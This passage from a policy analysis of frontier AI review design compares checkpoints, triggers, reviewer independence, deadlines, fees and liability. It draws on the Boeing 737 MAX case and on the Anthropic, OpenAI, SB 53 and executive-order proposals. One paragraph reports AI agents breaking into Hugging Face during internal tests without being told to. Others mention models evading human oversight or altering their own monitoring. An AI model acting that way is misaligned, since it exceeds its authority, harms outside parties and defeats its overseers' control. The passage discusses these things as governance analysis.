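American companies could accept inspectors from the same organisation, but China and the United States would each have to let outsiders into sites they consider vital to national security. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. According to Amodei, the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use it to ask about a suspicious event before they assume the worst, but it can't verify a pause.

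Whether an American slowdown is worthwhile without China depends mainly on how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it needs many years, far longer than America's lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, Lifland would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. But if Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, even a seven-month lead could provide a useful part of that time.

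### Can Britain act alone?

On 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing of frontier models before release. He told the BBC that Britain risked acting and then finding it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He also said that much of the race was between the United States and China. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created.

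This argument is more about access to AI than about who leads. A British law is unlikely to change who leads, because Britain's own companies aren't at the front (Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner). But such a law could make foreign companies launch late in Britain or not at all.

The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent testing before release to become normal for AI, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared worldwide AI spending of over £2 trillion a year with the institute's £80 million. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had gone further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends filling ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal right to examine models or power to stop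 their deployment. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Recent events give both sides some support. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, and the White House showed this in September when it asked American companies to delay the British tests. Britain had no testing law then, so avoiding regulation had not protected its access. But a British law couldn't have overruled the White House; it could only have kept the models off the British market until the institute had tested them, which would have given the companies a commercial reason to press for the tests.

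That would work only if companies valued the British market enough to wait. Companies eventually launched their delayed AI products in the European Union, but Britain is a smaller market, so they might be more willing to leave it until last. The risk also depends on the design of the law. Companies would have much less reason to stay away over a short test that the institute already performs voluntarily than over a long approval process.

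The government would rather get other countries to adopt the same safeguards first. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with common technical standards and independent verification. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, as Sandle reported.

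## Which design choices keep a review quick without emptying it?

Two laws that both require safety review of AI can have very different effects. One might require a short test of a few models, while the other makes every developer wait for a committee. The two laws differ in at least eight design choices.

| Choice | Effect on delay | Effect on displacement | Effect on the quality of review |
|---|---|---|---|
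| Where the checkpoint sits | Early review can interrupt research, while late review holds up customers | Review at release alone leaves internal use unchecked | Early on there is little to test, and later the model may already have done harm |
| What triggers it | A low threshold means more reviews and longer queues | A high one favours work just below it | Capability is a better guide to danger than size, but harder to measure |
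| Who decides | A company's own staff are usually quickest | Developers may pick the most lenient assessor | Assessors who depend on the developer may overlook faults |
| How many must agree | Each extra veto adds a chance of refusal | More vetoes make other places more attractive | A second reviewer catches some faults the first misses |
| How long they have | A deadline limits the wait | A predictable wait is easier to accept | Reviewers may rush |
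| What happens when time runs out | Automatic permission ends the wait | Developers may submit when reviewers are busy | Some models go out unexamined |
| Who pays | Fees can pay for more reviewers | Flat fees weigh most on small developers | An assessor may try to please whoever pays |
| Who can sue | Lawsuits before release can halt it | Unpredictable claims may keep products away | Liability rewards care that the rules don't mention |

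### Where the checkpoint sits

The other seven choices affect only the models that reach the checkpoint, so the checkpoint's position matters most. Most proposals put it at public release, which made sense when the main danger was misuse by customers. But risks are now emerging earlier, during development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

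When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company was running internal cybersecurity tests and had reduced its models' safeguards to see the full risk, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. A reviewer could have helped only by checking beforehand how well the company had contained the agents. A review before release would not have covered these versions, because OpenAI wasn't about to sell them, and requiring more tests wouldn't have helped, because the break-in happened during a test.

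Review at release also gives the developer longer sole use of its model. If the review delays the launch by 60 days, staff have 60 more days with a tool that nobody outside the company can use.

A checkpoint on training would cover everything that follows, but a reviewer has little to examine at the start, and any halt directly slows development. OpenAI wants documentation during frontier training, ideally a "safety case", which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

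Reviewing a model before staff begin using it widely is a promising compromise. People can test the model by then, but it isn't yet writing the company's code or running its experiments. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It keeps models in isolated computing environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff can use them.

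Starting safety tests before staff use a model need not delay its launch much. Suppose a model needs 30 days of tests and staff normally use it for 60 days before release. If testing starts only when the model is ready to sell, customers wait an extra 30 days. If the developer runs the most urgent tests in the seven days before staff use begins and the rest while staff are using the model, the launch is at most a week late. The developer would have to repeat some tests if it changed the model in the meantime.

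A company can escape a rule on internal use more easily than a rule on sales, because it could give its strongest models to a team abroad. A government could reduce this problem by making the earlier review a condition of selling the finished model at home. The company would then need the review wherever its staff worked, unless it never meant to sell the model or anything built with it.

### What California asks about internal use

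California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that covers decisions to use a model extensively inside the company and explains how they manage the risk that such a model will get around human oversight. About every three months, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

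The summaries give the state information but no power to refuse. The information may also arrive late. Anthropic released new versions of Opus an average of 57 days apart in 2026, so staff could start using a model, and customers could buy it, between two summaries. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to send the summaries.

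In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and 12 co-authors describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while public bodies verify their claims. They think the law will produce useful evidence for later rules but that California still needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

Verification is difficult from outside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally. An evaluator with only that access can ask a model questions but can't see whether the company's agents have permission to change its monitoring software.

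GovAI recommends that developers start giving independent assessors the employee-level access that Amodei proposed. The assessors would examine at least the monitoring, permissions and security controls of internal agents, and the models' alignment. They would work continuously, report in detail at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. Because they would work alongside the developer, they could add scrutiny without a waiting period.

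OpenAI began a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure place to work on site, a process for resolving disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. The pilot is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether assessors will find problems that OpenAI would have missed. It is also voluntary, and OpenAI's ability to end it gives the company some influence over the assessors.

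### What triggers a review

Computing power is a convenient trigger for review because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But the amount needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold. After three years it would take less than 4 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold in the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June.

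Modified models are another gap, because a small company can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer uses for later modifications as well as the original training, but most of its duties still wouldn't apply to a company with little revenue. A lower threshold would solve this only if it were low enough to also cover thousands of harmless projects.

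A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a computing threshold, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies. An agency could use both. Suppose 20 models a year exceed the computing threshold, a quick screening test takes three days per model, and five models then need a 30-day full review. The agency would spend 210 days on screening and reviews, compared with 600 if it fully reviewed all 20. The saving is worthwhile only if screening rarely misses a dangerous model. Screening would also have to cover some smaller models, perhaps those that score unusually well on public tests.

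Without a separate trigger for updates, every small improvement would need a review. Anthropic would require a new public safety report when a model is materially more capable than anything the developer has already deployed, or when a comparable model has materially weaker safeguards. Many small updates could add up to a large change without triggering a report. Ten improvements of 3 per cent each compound to 34 per cent, though none may look material compared with the previous version. Comparing each update with the last version that received a full review would close this gap.

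### Who decides, and how many must agree

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models Executive Order 14409 covers and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors. There are also no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early, so a company that is left out can't tell why.

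There is good reason for secrecy here, because a published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers and let developers train models to pass it. The federation would keep the secrecy but have research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standard, while federal agencies kept the final decision. The centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, so the extra step should be manageable. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the companies.

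There is a stronger case for adding a second reviewer than for giving that reviewer a veto. If two independent reviewers each notice 70 per cent of serious faults, together they notice 91 per cent. But if each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe models and both have a veto, together they block almost 10 per cent. If the second reviewer can publish its findings but not block the release, the review keeps much of the extra detection without the extra refusals, provided that whoever decides takes the findings seriously.

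Developers may hire whichever private assessor demands the least of them. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private firms should do the job at all, because governments usually license outside assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, and there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could also start sooner and would find it easier to use classified evidence. But the number of models could grow, so the institute accepts that a mixture of the two may be reasonable.

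### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has the longest experience of letting companies do part of their own safety reviews. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the time and staff to check every component of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who approved designs for its aircraft.

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly.

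The FAA at first kept most of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX. By four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2020 a House inquiry reported that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about problems and failed to pass them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the respondents who held this role said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the protection of the rudder cables.

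In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must also disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the main assumptions behind new features before it delegates their review.

Delegation may have saved Boeing time, but American airlines then couldn't fly the 737 MAX for 20 months. Closer review since has probably slowed certification too. Two later versions of the aircraft took years longer than Boeing had planned, although the company also had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines.

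The FAA case supports delegating routine AI checks more than delegating judgements about new dangers. Developers could run standard tests and let outsiders inspect the results, while a public reviewer examined any new capability and any late change to a model or its safeguards. The people who run the tests would also need a protected way to contact the reviewer. The government has the advantage of watching only a few frontier developers, but the FAA began with decades of evidence about why aircraft crash.

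### When time runs out

OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. The evaluation would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could only recommend changes, so the deadline would limit how long it could delay a release without taking away any power to block one.

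The Institute for Security and Technology criticises this default because it offers the least protection when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can examine two models at once and three developers submit in the same week, the third model may be released unexamined. A developer with a worrying model would then have a reason to submit it when the queue was long. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead. With a 30-day extension, the third model would launch at most a month late, whereas a rule that treated silence as refusal could delay it indefinitely.

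An extension should depend on evidence of danger as well as on how busy the reviewers are. A model that passed the early tests could go ahead on the original date, while one with an unexplained result would wait. This would preserve most of the benefit of a deadline without the rushed decisions that may have been a problem at the FDA. Under Anthropic's framework, it is a violation in itself if the evaluator had too little time or access for a thorough evaluation.

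Both arrangements need reviewers. A draft House bill implies funding for CAISI of about $100 million a year. If five developers each submitted six models a year, CAISI would have at most about $3.3 million per review, with nothing left for its other duties. The institute expects the tests to be fairly cheap to run, and expects skilled people to be the main constraint because AI companies pay them so much more. Many recruits would have to come from those companies, which makes conflict-of-interest rules important.

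OpenAI proposes adding duties gradually as CAISI grows. That is sensible, but OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before CAISI was ready, developers could face less oversight than they do now. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state laws in force until federal reviews begin.

### Who pays, and can newcomers afford it?

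Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a developer that hires and pays them. Anthropic suggests that the industry could pay evaluators through a common fund, without letting each company choose its own. User fees could also shorten review queues, as they probably did for medicines.

The size of the fee affects competition. A $10 million evaluation would take 1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $50 million. This is one reason for the objection that approval favours incumbents. Another is that large companies have most of the expertise, so they can help write the tests. Evidence from medical devices gives the objection some support, because new firms entered the market much more often when the FDA moved a type of device to lighter review.

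Supporters reply that revenue and spending thresholds exempt most start-ups. That helps while a company is small, but the institute points out that review could still be a costly barrier when it tries to join the frontier. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would lower that cost, and publishing the test methods that aren't sensitive would let newcomers prepare, but companies that had been through review before would still have an advantage. A government may still accept some loss of competition rather than let a small company release a model that would be too dangerous for a large one to release.

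### Who can sue, and for what?

A developer might sue over a refusal, opponents might sue over an approval, and victims might sue for damages after an accident. Only the first two kinds of lawsuit can directly affect whether a model is on the market while the case continues. Environmental review shows how much power opponents gain if a project must stop while they challenge its paperwork.

Developers need some way to challenge a bad decision. Anthropic suggests a fast court process and would not let the agency act on its own view of the risk. If danger were imminent, though, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

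Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that American courts would probably allow approval regulation in principle. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a release permit requirement could survive a legal challenge even if it did affect speech. But Congress would have to pass a law giving an agency the power, and the usual procedures for writing detailed rules may be too slow for AI. Congress could reduce that problem by setting the purpose and limits of the review in law and letting the agency update the tests.

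In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained why liability for damages and rules set in advance can work better together than either does alone. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $300 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its expected liability is $100 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. A reviewer can require the safeguard even though leaving it out would save the developer money.

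But the reviewer may not know about every cheap precaution the developer could take. Liability gives the developer a reason to take the ones the reviewer misses. In Shavell's model, the best standard to set in advance is therefore less strict than it would be without liability. A shorter list of mandatory tests would also reduce delay.

The combination fails if approval protects a company from lawsuits. The medical device study points to this risk, since reported harm fell when manufacturers lost both FDA review and their legal protection. Anthropic says compliance should give no immunity, and OpenAI also opposes blanket protection, but it hasn't specified how careful a developer must be to avoid liability. Even when a developer is liable, compensation can't reverse a catastrophe.

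### How the current proposals compare

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | State law | Voluntary federal programme |
| Check before release | Developer tests; outside evaluators regularly review its risk reports | CAISI evaluates the model | Developer publishes its own assessment | Government gets up to 30 days' access before trusted partners do |
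| Internal use | Reports cover substantially riskier internal models | Periodic outside assessments | Regular summaries to the state | No separate review before staff use |
| Trigger | 10^25 operations, plus high revenue or research spending | "Most capable" models, with thresholds still to be set | 10^26 operations, plus high revenue for most duties | Classified test of cyberattack ability |
| Who can stop a release | An agency, possibly only through a court | Only the developer | Only the developer | Only the developer |
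| If reviewers need more time | A rushed evaluation is a violation | Developer may release | No waiting period | Developer may release |

Amodei's essay is firmer than his company's framework, which offers several ways to give a government the power to block or deter unsafe releases and lets the government start with a lighter version. Both limit that power to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen those risks. Amodei also thinks stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

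The differences are clearest when an evaluation goes badly. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a finished model can help with a serious cyberattack despite its safeguards. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would have to publish the finding and explain its response, but could still release the model. Under Anthropic's, an agency could seek a fine or ask for a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. California could fine the developer for breaking its own published framework. The executive order adds no power to intervene, though the government could try to use export law, as it did with Fable 5.

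If the developer instead kept the model for its own staff, none of the four would require it to get permission first. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A checkpoint at release could not enforce such a limit, because the developer would already have built the system.
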